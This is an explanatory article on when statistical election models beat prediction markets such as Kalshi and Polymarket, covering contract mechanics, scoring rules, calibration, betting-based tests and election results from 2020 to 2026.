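# When statistical models outperform prediction markets, and why markets misprice

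## Prediction markets, statistical models and how forecasts are scored

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and many readers treat its prices as probabilities. A statistical model estimates the probability of the same event from data, and the two can differ widely. On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, traders on the exchange Kalshi priced Sherrod Brown's chance of winning Ohio's Senate seat at 70% (Verbalaitis, 2026, *Prediction Markets Forecast Trump’s Worst Nightmare*). The election model from the data firm Decision Desk HQ gave him a 54% chance (Stevenson, 2026, *Final Polls Reveal Democrats’ Chances of Flipping the Senate*). Brown won, but a single result is weak evidence of which forecast was better.

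### One contract, from trade to payout

A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens (YES) or does not happen (NO), and nothing otherwise. One example is a YES contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 presidential election. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a study of 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, Le (2026) reports that presidential contracts traded near 62 cents on the evening of the vote.

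Traders set that price through their offers, not the exchange. The exchange keeps an order book, a public list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the lowest prices available are 63 cents for YES and 39 cents for NO. NO is available at 39 cents because someone has offered to pay 61 cents for YES, and the two sides of a contract together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. The best bid for YES is therefore 61 cents, the best asking price is 63 cents, and the 2-cent difference is the bid–ask spread.

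A trader who wants YES can buy immediately at 63 cents, as a taker, or offer 62 cents and wait, as a maker. The maker pays less but may never find a partner. If another trader takes the NO side for 38 cents, the exchange holds $1, and either trader can sell their side to somebody else before the result. Resolution is the official decision on whether the event happened. Trump won, so whoever held YES collected the $1 and whoever held NO got nothing. A YES holder who had paid 62 cents made a profit of 38 cents before fees.

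The "price" of a contract is slightly imprecise, because Kalshi displays the last traded price as a percentage, and that trade may have happened at either end of the spread. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. The last YES trade was at 28 cents, but a new buyer had to pay 32. Only $33.60 worth was on offer at 32 cents, with another $3,336 at 33 cents, so a buyer with $4,000 to spend would have bought everything at both prices. In a liquid market, traders can buy or sell large sums quickly without moving the price much.

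A YES price of 62 cents can be read as a 62% chance because a YES contract pays q dollars on average if the true chance is q. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to make 8 cents by buying YES at 62 cents, and one who believes it is 55% expects to make 7 cents by buying NO at 38 cents. Buying YES pushes the YES price up and buying NO pushes it down, so the price settles where the two balance.

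Whether that balance point equals the traders' average belief depends on how they bet. In a result summarized by Bürgi and colleagues, Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders don't mind risk and stake everything they have, a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At 62 cents, that range is 38% to 86%, too wide to be a useful forecast. Other economists found that price equals average belief by assuming that beliefs are spread symmetrically and that traders size their bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth (a cautious rule under which nobody bets everything). Reading 62 cents as 62% is therefore a reasonable default, but one has to check it against outcomes.

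### The case for trusting the price

The main argument for market prices, which Friedrich Hayek made in 1945, is that they can combine useful knowledge scattered among many people without anyone having to collect it. This doesn't require the average trader to be right. In a prediction market, someone who knows that a 62-cent contract is worth 75 cents can profit by buying it, and buying it pushes the price toward 75 cents. People who know little lose money and have less to bet next time. In 2008, Kenneth Arrow and 21 other social scientists, a group that included four Nobel laureates in economics, published "The Promise of Prediction Markets", which urged US regulators to loosen restrictions on these markets. Some evidence supported their case, since prices on an experimental exchange at the University of Iowa had come closer than opinion polls to the vote shares in the 1988 presidential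 election.

If the argument holds, it should be hard for a public model to beat a liquid market, because anyone can bet on what the model implies. Decision Desk HQ gave Brown a 54% chance in Ohio, so a trader who trusted it could have bought NO on Brown for about 30 cents and expected 46 cents back overnight. A profitability test simulates bets like this over many events. Too few people made the bet to move the price, presumably because most traders had seen the 54% and gave it limited weight. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told Croucher (2026), in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, that prices reflect how bettors read the polls, plus clues such as early voting. On that view, market prices include the models' information and add to it.

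Professional investors are entering prediction markets, where their trades could correct mispricing. In *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026), Eric Zitzewitz, an economist who studies these markets, says one group of institutions trades against the habitual errors of small bettors. The hedge fund AQR said it was exploring whether its models suited prediction markets.

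But the argument requires a trader who knows better, has money to spare, and can make enough profit to justify the expense and effort. There are signs that these conditions often aren't met. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien told Croucher he was puzzled that Kalshi and Polymarket can price the same outcome differently for long stretches. Two days before the midterms, the chance of a Democratic Senate stood at 69% on Kalshi and 72% on Polymarket. Buying YES on Kalshi for 69 cents and NO on Polymarket for 28 cents would apparently have cost 97 cents and returned a certain dollar. Three cents may be too little to cover the fees and justify the effort, but in that case neither price can be trusted to within three points.

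### What a statistical model does

A statistical model is a stated procedure that turns data such as polls, past results or sensor readings into a probability. A bare poll-based election model averages the polls, with more weight on recent and larger ones, to get an expected lead. It then looks at past elections to see how far such averages tend to miss, and works out how often the candidate would still win given misses of that size. If the expected lead is m points and the misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points, then

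P(win) = Φ(m / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its center.

Ohio shows how sensitive the probability is to the expected lead. The polling average at Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, had Brown ahead by 3 points. If the typical miss is 5 points, the formula gives Φ(0.6), or 73%. With the same typical miss, Kalshi's 70% corresponds to an expected lead of 2.6 points and Decision Desk HQ's 54% to a lead of half a point. A difference of about 2 points in the expected lead therefore produces the gap of 16 percentage points between their probabilities. Gelman told Croucher that public polls had overstated Democrats by two or three points on average in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so two modelers could easily differ by this much if only one of them expected a similar error again.

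Real models add economic conditions, incumbency and links between states, and modelers disagree about all of them. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists final forecasts for a Democratic Senate of 82% from Silver Bulletin, 79% from Morris's own FiftyPlusOne, and even odds from *The Economist*. Polymarket at 76% and Kalshi at 75.5% fell inside that range. Nobody can check the claim that "models beat the market" until the person making it specifies which model, ideally before the result. Modelers can rerun any such model on past elections to find where it went wrong, which they can't do with a market price, but the model uses only the information people put into it.

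### The venues

Six exchanges supply nearly all the evidence on real-money markets:

- The Iowa Electronic Markets, a research exchange at the University of Iowa that dates from the 1988 election, caps stakes and charged no fees in its early years.
- Intrade, a commercial exchange in Ireland, drew many American political bettors until it closed in 2013.
- PredictIt, a US political market that opened in 2014, ran for years under tight caps on stakes.
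- Betfair is a British exchange where customers take each other's bets on sport and politics. It has good prices but a fairly small share of online betting, as Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, point out.
- Kalshi won a license from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, in November 2020, without the stake caps of Iowa and PredictIt.
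- Polymarket began as a cryptocurrency exchange with pseudonymous traders around the world, paid a $1.4 million penalty to the same regulator in 2022, and reentered the US by buying a licensed exchange.

Kalshi and Polymarket are now far larger than the other prediction markets. In October 2026 Kalshi handled $98.15 billion of trading and Polymarket's US exchange $14.77 billion, according to Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026). These are face values, which count every contract at the $1 it might pay, even if the buyer paid one cent. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), citing the venture firm a16z crypto, reports that traders on all prediction markets paid $22.7 billion in cash for contracts with a face value of $123.6 billion. Face value overstates spending most for parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. Tupikova's *Kalshi's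 $3bn Saturday* (2026) reports that long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3 billion volume on one Saturday in September, on stakes of $4.1 million.

The money also doesn't go where a forecaster might want it. Sports and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November, Chernikova reports, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Election trading varies widely between cycles. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $2.7 billion traded on the two exchanges on 2026 races, compared with $8.5 billion on 2024 races. The typical contract is also small. Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi data from 2021 to April 2025, before most of the growth, and found that the median contract attracted $8,982 in total, while the busiest tenth averaged over $500,000. The efficiency argument is strongest for that busiest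 tenth.

The press often mentions two other sites alongside these. Manifold is a market with an order book and prices, but its users trade in play money, so they earn reputation more than income from correct forecasts. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users into a community forecast. It is not a market, because users don't trade with each other.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brown won, so Kalshi's 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 and the 54% from Decision Desk HQ's model scores (1 − 0.54)² = 0.21. Had Brown lost, the scores would have been 0.49 for Kalshi and 0.29 for the model, and the model would have done better.

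The score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when p = q. The second comes from the randomness of the outcome. It is the same for every forecaster and usually far larger, so differences between good forecasters look small. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), from the company Good Judgment, compares Polymarket with the company's "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, on 16 races. The Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. About two fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the Superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%.

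The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher (closer to zero) is better. For Brown's win, Kalshi scores ln 0.70 = −0.36 and Decision Desk HQ scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. The log and Brier scores differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The choice of score can therefore determine which forecaster ranks higher on contracts for rare events.

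Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If about 70 of 100 contracts that traded at 70 cents pay out, the prices were calibrated, and if 85 do, they were too low. Le finds such errors on Kalshi, where contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. Le summarizes these comparisons with a calibration slope, which is 1 when prices are neither too close to 50 cents nor too extreme. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. About 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in YES, so a forecaster who said 38% every time would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.236, but would not have distinguished likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

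### One miss and many

On the morning of Brazil's 25 October 2026 presidential runoff, both big exchanges gave Flávio Bolsonaro a roughly 80% chance of winning, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won. Kalshi traders had also given less than a 10% chance to each of two candidates who won Democratic primaries that year, in Florida and Wisconsin. Croucher, writing before the midterms, suggested that if a second 80% favorite lost within nine days, it would look less like bad luck.

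An 80% favorite should lose one time in five. If two such favorites are named in advance and their contests are independent, both should lose only 4% of the time, so seeing both lose would be mildly suspicious. But observers mostly pick out the famous misses afterwards, from exchanges that list many thousands of contracts. A third of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at 10 cents or less, and even if prices in that range were perfect, some of these long shots would regularly win. Detecting miscalibration requires checking the whole set of similar contracts, and the set must be fairly large. If 100 independent contracts are priced at 80 cents and the market is perfectly calibrated, the number that pay out will still range from 72 to 88 in about 95% of cases.

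Elections make this harder because their results are not independent. Gelman notes that when one party's supporters are less likely to answer pollsters in one state, they tend to be less likely to answer in others, so polls can miss in the same direction in most of the close races. Sixteen Senate races on one night therefore provide much less evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than sixteen independent races would.

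## How to test whether a model beats a market

The simplest test compares the model's and the market's average Brier or log scores on the same contracts. Analysts also use the calibration slope, simulated bets based on the model's probabilities, and regressions that test whether the model contains information missing from the price. These tests can disagree about the same forecasts because a model that is less accurate than the price can still be right about whether the price is too high or too low, or improve a forecast that combines the two.

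### Average scores

Election models publish a new probability every day, so researchers usually score each day's forecast and average the scores. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) object in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that a flawed forecast can improve its average score by drifting away from a sensible level and then predictably returning, as long as the drift was toward the side that eventually won.

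*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes how Nate Silver's 2024 model assumed that the Democratic convention in late August would temporarily boost Kamala Harris's polls, and so subtracted one to two points from her polling averages. Her polls stayed flat, so the discount lowered her standing in the model. The model's probability of a Trump win rose for two weeks and then drifted back. No market price or competing model showed the same movement.

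Suppose a market had stayed at 50% through an episode like this, while the model spent half its days at 50% and half at 60%. After a Trump win, the model would have a better average Brier score than the market (0.205 against 0.25), even though anyone who understood the adjustment could have predicted the return to 50%. A trader following the model would have bought and sold Trump contracts at 50 cents, making no profit.

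The average Brier score also ignores the order in which forecasts arrive. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, imagines two people forecasting a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, while Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and both have an average score of 0.145. But Bob twice moves to the forecast Alice made a quarter earlier. If they start with $50 each and bet against each other every quarter, Alice wins $9.45 from Bob. She would win the same amount if the home team lost, because by the last quarter they agree and close out all their bets.

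### The calibration slope

Le estimates the calibration slope by fitting this equation to past trades:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b · logit(price)

Here y is 1 if the contract's event happened and 0 if it didn't, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1.

The intercept a measures error in the same direction at every price. If b = 1 and a = −0.2, YES is always too expensive, and contracts at 50 cents pay out only 45% of the time. The slope b measures whether prices are too close to 50 cents or too far from it. If a = 0 and b = 1.5, contracts at 70 cents pay out 78% of the time and contracts at 10 cents only 3.6% of the time. Likely events are then too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive, a pattern called the favorite–longshot bias. A slope below 1 means the opposite. Slopes differ by subject and by time to resolution, so opposite errors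 can cancel out and leave a pooled slope near 1.

The slope describes the price without comparing it to a rival model. If b is reliably 1.5, the corrected price is a simple statistical model that beats the market. But a slope of 1 doesn't show that the price is hard to beat, since calibrated prices can still be uninformative.

Thousands of trades in one contract all share a single outcome, so a regression that treats each trade as an independent observation can look far more precise than it is. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), a study of how locked-up money affects prices, uses one price per contract per day and calculates margins of error by treating each contract, rather than each price, as independent.

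### A trader who believes the model

The profitability test replaces the score with an imaginary trader's profit. In *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021), the trader starts with $1,000 for each of 13 competitive states in the 2020 presidential election and believes whatever probability *The Economist*'s model gives that day. The trader also has risk preferences, which determine how much to stake on a given disagreement with the price. The authors use the utility function

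u(w) = w^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where w is final wealth and a higher ρ means more caution. At ρ = 1 the function becomes ln w, and this is the case they report. Every day the trader rebalances, buying or selling at the closing price on PredictIt to reach the holdings with the highest expected utility, without ever risking more money than is in the account. There are no fees and no bid–ask spread.

Suppose the model's probability is 60% and the price is 50 cents. With log utility, the trader stakes the fraction (p − q) / (1 − q) of wealth on YES, where p is the model's probability and q is the price. This rule is known as the Kelly criterion. Here the fraction is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. Out of $1,000, the trader spends $200 on 400 contracts, and ends up with $1,200 if the event happens and $800 if it doesn't. The changes in log wealth are

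- event happens: ln(1,200 / 1,000) = 0.182 = ln 0.60 − ln 0.50
- event doesn't happen: ln(800 / 1,000) = −0.223 = ln 0.40 − ln 0.50

In both cases the change equals the model's log score minus the market's. Log scores add up across independent events (*Who has the best probabilities?*, 2025), so the same holds for a series of such bets. If the trader holds every bet to resolution, the profitability test with log utility is therefore a comparison of log scores.

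Rebalancing makes it a different test. Suppose that the next day the price rises to 60 cents and the model's probability stays at 60%. The trader sells all 400 contracts for $240 and has $1,040 regardless of the outcome. The trader profits because the model's probability was at 60% before the market price got there.

Wisconsin in 2020 shows both sources of profit. Sethi and colleagues' trader initially bet against Joe Biden there because the market price was above the model's probability that he would win. It began to reverse this position in late April, and by the eve of the election it held almost 1,500 Biden contracts and less than $90 in cash. The portfolio was then worth $1,089 at market prices, a 9% gain that the trader could have kept by selling. Biden's win raised its value to $1,574, but a loss would have left only the cash.

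#### Profit without accuracy

Trading on a model can make money even when the model is less accurate than the market price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates a 90% chance when the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. The model is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, but buying a YES contract still earns 10 cents on average. The trade is profitable on average as long as the model's estimate is on the same side of the price as the true chance, but the model has a better expected Brier score than the market only if its estimate is closer to the true chance.

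How much this matters depends on how the trader sizes bets. Crane and Strumpf's trader buys one contract per contest per day, so an overconfident forecast of 90% leads to the same bet as a sensible forecast of 60%. A log-utility trader who believed the 90% forecast would stake 80% of their wealth on it. Their log wealth would fall by an average of 0.29 per bet, so a series of these bets would be ruinous.

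Gu and colleagues prove that for any score that rewards honest probabilities, there is a matching way to size bets that makes money on average whenever the model beats the price on that score, given enough liquidity. For the Brier score, one version is to buy 2(p − q) YES contracts (or to bet on NO if this is negative). If the true chance is t, then

expected profit = 2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)²

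The square brackets contain the model's accuracy advantage over the market. The last term is never negative, so a more accurate model always has an expected profit, but a model can also have an expected profit without being more accurate.

A profitability test's results could also depend on the arbitrary choice of ρ. Sethi and colleagues report that varying the trader's risk preferences over a large range did not reverse the ranking of forecasters in their 2024 data.

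Beuoy ran simulations in which the correct model was known, to test whether a betting contest between two models identified it more often than average Brier scores did. When the wrong model overreacted to recent points, the contest identified the correct model 96% of the time and the Brier score 80% of the time. When the wrong model underestimated one team's chance of winning each point (50% instead of 53%), the contest was right 76% of the time and the Brier score 80.5%. Carrying winnings over from game to game removed most of the cases in which the contest did worse. So betting is particularly good at exposing forecasts that move without good reason, but it isn't always better on a single event.

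### Does the model add anything to the price?

A model can lose to the market and still contain something that traders have missed. One can check by adding it to the calibration regression:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b · logit(price) + c · logit(model)

If c is zero, the model adds nothing once the price is known. Suppose instead that a = 0, b = 0.7 and c = 0.3. When the price is 60 cents and the model's probability is 75%, the best combined estimate is 65%.

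Andrew Gelman, who worked on *The Economist*'s 2024 model, favors this criterion in a blog post on the 2025 paper, also titled *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. He argues that since the market exists, it makes sense to judge a public forecast by the predictive power it adds. This also seems like the right criterion for a reader who can use both forecasts. In the 2020 data, *The Economist*'s model and PredictIt had nearly identical average scores, and Sethi and colleagues found that a simple average of the two forecasts beat both. That suggests the model added information, though an average can also score better just by correcting badly calibrated prices. The regression separates these explanations because a and b absorb the calibration error.

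Models and prices usually move together, which makes b and c hard to estimate separately. Gelman mentions an unusual Iowa poll, published a few days before the 2024 election, that shifted both. Adding a variable to a regression also never worsens its fit to past data, so c has to be estimated on one set of events and the regression tested on another.

Gelman expects markets to do better with one-of-a-kind information, such as the possibility in 2024 that Biden would drop out, which the models didn't include. He expects models to do better with numerical data from an ongoing process, such as a new poll, because a model can calculate how much the poll should matter given all the other polls, states and dates. He suggests that a bettor might start from the market's odds and, when new data arrive, use the change in public forecasts to decide how far to adjust those odds.

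### How many events it takes

Suppose a model gives 65% to each of a series of independent events, the market gives 60%, and the model is right. When an event happens, the model's log score is better by ln(0.65 / 0.60) = 0.080. When it doesn't, the model's score is worse by 0.134. The average advantage is

0.65 × 0.080 − 0.35 × 0.134 ≈ 0.0053

and the standard deviation from event to event is 0.102, about 19 times as large. After n events the standard error of the average is 0.102 / √n. The expected advantage equals two standard errors when

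n = (2 × 0.102 / 0.0053)² ≈ 1,500

Even with 1,500 events, the model would miss that threshold through bad luck about half the time, and it would need about 3,000 for an 80% chance of reaching it. After 100 events, the market would have the better score about 30% of the time. Larger disagreements take far fewer events to judge. If the model's correct probability is 70% instead of 65%, the 1,500 figure drops to about 350. The numbers are almost the same for the Brier score.

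Trading profits are just as noisy. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, GPT-5.6 Terra made 231 trades against market prices and lost 5.7 cents per dollar when it held its positions to settlement. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 28.7 cents to a gain of 19.1 cents.

Elections provide far fewer events than they seem to. If n score gaps have an average correlation of r with each other, their average is only as precise as one from

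n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent events. With r = 0.2, which is only an illustration, fifty state races on one night are worth 4.6 independent events, and no number of additional races that night could bring the total above 5. After the 2020 election, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, found that most state results had fallen inside their model's 95% intervals, but put this down to luck. Had Biden done slightly better, all fifty would have been inside, and had he done slightly worse, many would have been outside.

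Gelman called the 2025 profitability test "only a sample of size 1", despite its long daily series. All its contests came from one national election. The result could also depend on one modeling decision, as Gelman is fairly sure that *The Economist* would have done better if it had adopted the ideas of his colleague Ben Goodrich.

Repeated daily forecasts don't solve this problem. Sethi and colleagues had more than 2,800 forecasts from each source for 2020, but for only 13 outcomes. They tested their trader's overall profit by reversing the results in the closest states. The trader still made money when any one result was reversed, but would have lost money if both Arizona and Wisconsin, which Biden won by a combined 31,141 votes, had gone the other way.

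The result of a test also depends on which outcomes it scores. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood note that a model can be better on average across states but worse at predicting the presidency, because a few large swing states matter far more than the rest. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues worry in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) that when calibration is this hard to check, forecasters' incentives may influence how much uncertainty they report.

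### Alexander's argument about 2024

Scott Alexander's blog post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) makes a similar point about Trump's victory. Just before the election, Polymarket and other real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance, while Metaculus and other forecasters who didn't use real money gave him about 50%. His win was 1.2 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second, so by Bayes' theorem the odds that Polymarket was more accurate should rise by a factor of 1.2. Alexander's confidence in Metaculus fell from 90% to 88%. Someone who started out 50% confident in each should have ended up 55% confident in Polymarket.

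The arithmetic is correct, and the imaginary trader's wealth grew by the same factor of 1.2 after the winning bet at 60% against 50 cents. If Polymarket's 60% were right in a long series of such contests, Alexander would need about 110 of them for the expected evidence to lower his confidence in Metaculus from 90% to 50%.

Taking Trump's margin of victory into account adds little to the case for the markets, even though he won all seven battleground states. Suppose forecasts typically miss the lead by 5 points. A 50% chance of winning then corresponds to an expected tie, and a 60% chance to an expected lead of 1.3 points. A 2-point win is 1.07 times as likely under the 60% forecast as under the 50% forecast, and a 5-point win is 1.25 times as likely.

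Alexander's starting point of 90% is easier to dispute. He based it partly on 2022, when forecasters without real money beat every real-money market in one comparison. That was also a single election, so by his own reasoning it shouldn't have moved him far. He also cites a longer comparison in which markets and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight were about equally good. He argues too that real-money markets have a history of strange prices and that one trader's enormous bets had raised Trump's price. These claims about how prices form could be right or wrong whoever won. A reader can therefore agree that the result was weak evidence without accepting that Metaculus had been the better guide.

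The same reasoning limits what the markets' supporters can conclude. Crane and Strumpf write that Kalshi beat leading forecasters "decisively" in 2024. But in the national race, every market gave Trump a higher chance of winning than every model did throughout the month they scored, so a Harris win would have reversed the ranking. Their imaginary trader who followed *The Economist*'s model in that race lost the entire stake because every bet that month was on Harris.

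### Matching hours, contracts and information

The safest comparison uses the last market price before the model's update. An evening price can include news that came out after the model was published that morning. The problem is worst on election day. PredictIt's closing price that day came after results had started to arrive, so Crane and Strumpf used the opening price instead.

The contracts must match as well. Betfair listed only 25 of the 56 state presidential contests in Crane and Strumpf's data, mostly competitive ones. Its Brier score was 0.105, and Kalshi's on the same contests and days was 0.101. Kalshi's overall score of 0.041 would make it look far more accurate than Betfair. Good Judgment is a company with a stake in the answer, but its *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* sensibly compares forecasts of central bank decisions only on meetings and days that both sources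 covered.

Including easy contests makes every forecaster look more accurate. Kalshi's score worsens from 0.041 across all 56 contests to 0.182 in the seven battleground states. *Predicting, resulting, zeros, and when not to trade*, from Blockworks, presents Polymarket's overall score of 0.058 as "spookily" accurate, but that score means little unless we know how many of the contracts were ever in doubt. Claims of being "98% correct" have the same problem. If 43 of 50 states are safe, a forecaster who gets six of the other seven right reaches 98%, but one who flips a coin for those seven still averages 93%. Comparing two forecasters on the same contracts helps, although easy contracts still shrink the average difference between them. Kalshi's lead over *The Economist*'s model was 0.031 in the battlegrounds and 0.005 across all contests.

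Finally, models and markets are rarely independent. Traders read the models' forecasts, so some of a market's accuracy may come from the models, and prices might be worse without them. Models can also draw on market prices. *ForecastGym* found that showing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price cut its disagreement with the market by about half. A forecast made this way can score well without adding much to the price, so a test of an AI model's own forecasting ability should hide the price until the model has given a probability.

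## Elections: where models beat the markets and where they did not

Election markets became known for beating polls. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz found that the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the final vote than 74% of 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The markets' advantage was larger further from election day. Supporters still cite this record, for example in *Skin in the Game*, an opinion piece hostile to pollsters.

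But a raw poll is a weak benchmark for markets, because it measures how people would vote today. Large early leads tend to shrink, so a candidate who is 12 points ahead in June should expect to win by less. Traders can adjust the poll's headline number for this. In 2008 Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien made a similar adjustment, using past elections to estimate how much of a lead usually survives from each stage of a campaign. Their projections were more accurate than the Iowa market prices. Wlezien still considers comparisons of polls with markets rather silly, according to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026).

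In a 2009 study of the 2008 election, David Rothschild turned polls into forecasts and corrected Intrade prices for the favorite–longshot bias. After both adjustments, the market was more accurate than the polls early in the campaign and in uncertain races. So the Iowa record exaggerated the markets' advantage, but adjusting the polls didn't always eliminate it.

Polls also report vote shares rather than probabilities, a difference that news coverage often ignores. On the morning after the 2026 midterms, Williams (2026) reported in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets had largely outperformed late polls in identifying the winners of several key races. But an accurate poll can still show the wrong candidate ahead in a tight race, and the market prices already reflected the polls. Statistical models are the fairer comparison because they make adjustments that raw polls lack.

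### 2020: a profit that depended on Biden

Sethi and colleagues tested *The Economist*'s model against PredictIt in 13 competitive states over the seven months before the 2020 election. A simulated trader who bet according to the model's forecasts turned $13,000 into $15,045, a return of 16%. By the end, the trader was betting on Biden everywhere except Texas. The trader made $3,311 in the eight states Biden won. In the five he lost, the trader made $27 in Texas and lost $1,293 across the other four.

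Almost all of this profit came with the election results. On the eve of the election, the trader's holdings were worth $13,038 at market prices, so seven months of trading had roughly broken even. Wisconsin was an exception, as the trader was already 9% ahead there. Overall, prices had not moved toward the model's forecasts, and the profit came from what was nearly a single bet that Biden would do better than PredictIt's traders expected.

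The average Brier scores were 0.152 for the model and 0.154 for the market, but their errors were in different states. The model gave Biden a 78% chance in Florida and 67% in North Carolina, and he lost both. PredictIt's prices for Biden were too low in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which he won comfortably. The model's best call was Wisconsin, where it gave Biden a 97% chance, but it was also the luckiest because he won by only 0.6 percentage points.

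PredictIt was also a flawed benchmark. On 8 November, the day after news organizations had called the election, customers traded more than 2.7 million contracts on six states that Biden had already won. Prices that day implied that he had only an 86% chance of winning Arizona and a 93% chance of winning Nevada. Sethi and colleagues suggest that traders who were certain Trump would win had also been distorting prices before the election.

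In earlier work, Crane and Vinson tested FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecasts against the same exchange, PredictIt, and got a less favorable result. As Crane and Strumpf summarize it, a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have profited only on near-certain contracts, which traded below $1 because of PredictIt's fees and position limits. The market did better on contracts whose outcome was in doubt. The results for 2020 therefore depend on which model is tested.

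### 2022: the wave that didn't arrive

The models won more clearly in the 2022 midterms. First Sigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* scored several sources on a rescaled log score, where certainty in the right outcome earns 10 and a forecast of 50% earns 0. A source that gave the eventual winner of a race an 80% chance would earn 6.8, and one that gave 20% would earn −13.2.

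FiveThirtyEight's model beat PredictIt, Polymarket, the play-money market Manifold and Election Betting Odds, a site that averages market prices. Only Metaculus did better. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* points out that the two best sources relied least on betting. First Sigma warns against reading too much into the scores. That caution is sensible because all the races took place on the same night and were affected by the same national mood.

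*How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that the polls were very accurate on average while market prices implied a Republican wave. It suggests that bettors were following the conventional wisdom that voters turn against the president's party. That had been a reasonable forecast a year earlier, but it was out of date by November. In this case, traders' departures from the polls made the forecast worse.

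### 2024: the presidency and the House

In 2024 traders again expected Republicans to do better than the models predicted, and this time the traders were right. Sethi and colleagues ran their profitability test on three models, from FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Silver Bulletin, using Polymarket prices from early August to election day. The contracts covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. None of the models beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races.

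Crane and Strumpf's study of the final month gives returns by model and type of race. The returns are for a hypothetical trader who buys one contract per contest per day at Kalshi's price and pays no fees. Kalshi supplied some of the data. The table shows average Brier scores and the trader's return per dollar.

| Contests | Kalshi score | FiveThirtyEight score | *The Economist* score | Return following FiveThirtyEight | Return following *The Economist* |
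|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 | −92% | −100% |
| Presidency, 7 battleground states | 0.182 | 0.230 | 0.213 | −83% | −50% |
| Senate, 19 races | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 | +5% | −7% |
| House, 24 districts | 0.241 | 0.192 | – | +58% | – |

Silver Bulletin, which Crane and Strumpf could score only on the national race, got 0.241, and a trader following it would also have lost 92 cents per dollar. These large losses exaggerate how much the models and markets disagreed. The models gave Trump a 50% or 51% chance on average, and the large markets gave him between 57% and 60%, but a trader who buys one contract a day loses the full price of every Harris contract even if the disagreement is small. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so forecasts did better in both of the first two rows mostly by giving him a higher probability.

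Polymarket had the best national score, at 0.166, because its price for Trump was the highest. One trader was building a very large Trump position there at the time, but Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the difference that trader's buying explains.

The two studies reached different results for the Senate. In their abstract, Sethi and colleagues group it with the less visible races in which some models did well, while Crane and Strumpf found returns close to zero. The studies used different exchanges, periods and betting rules, so each could be right about its own data.

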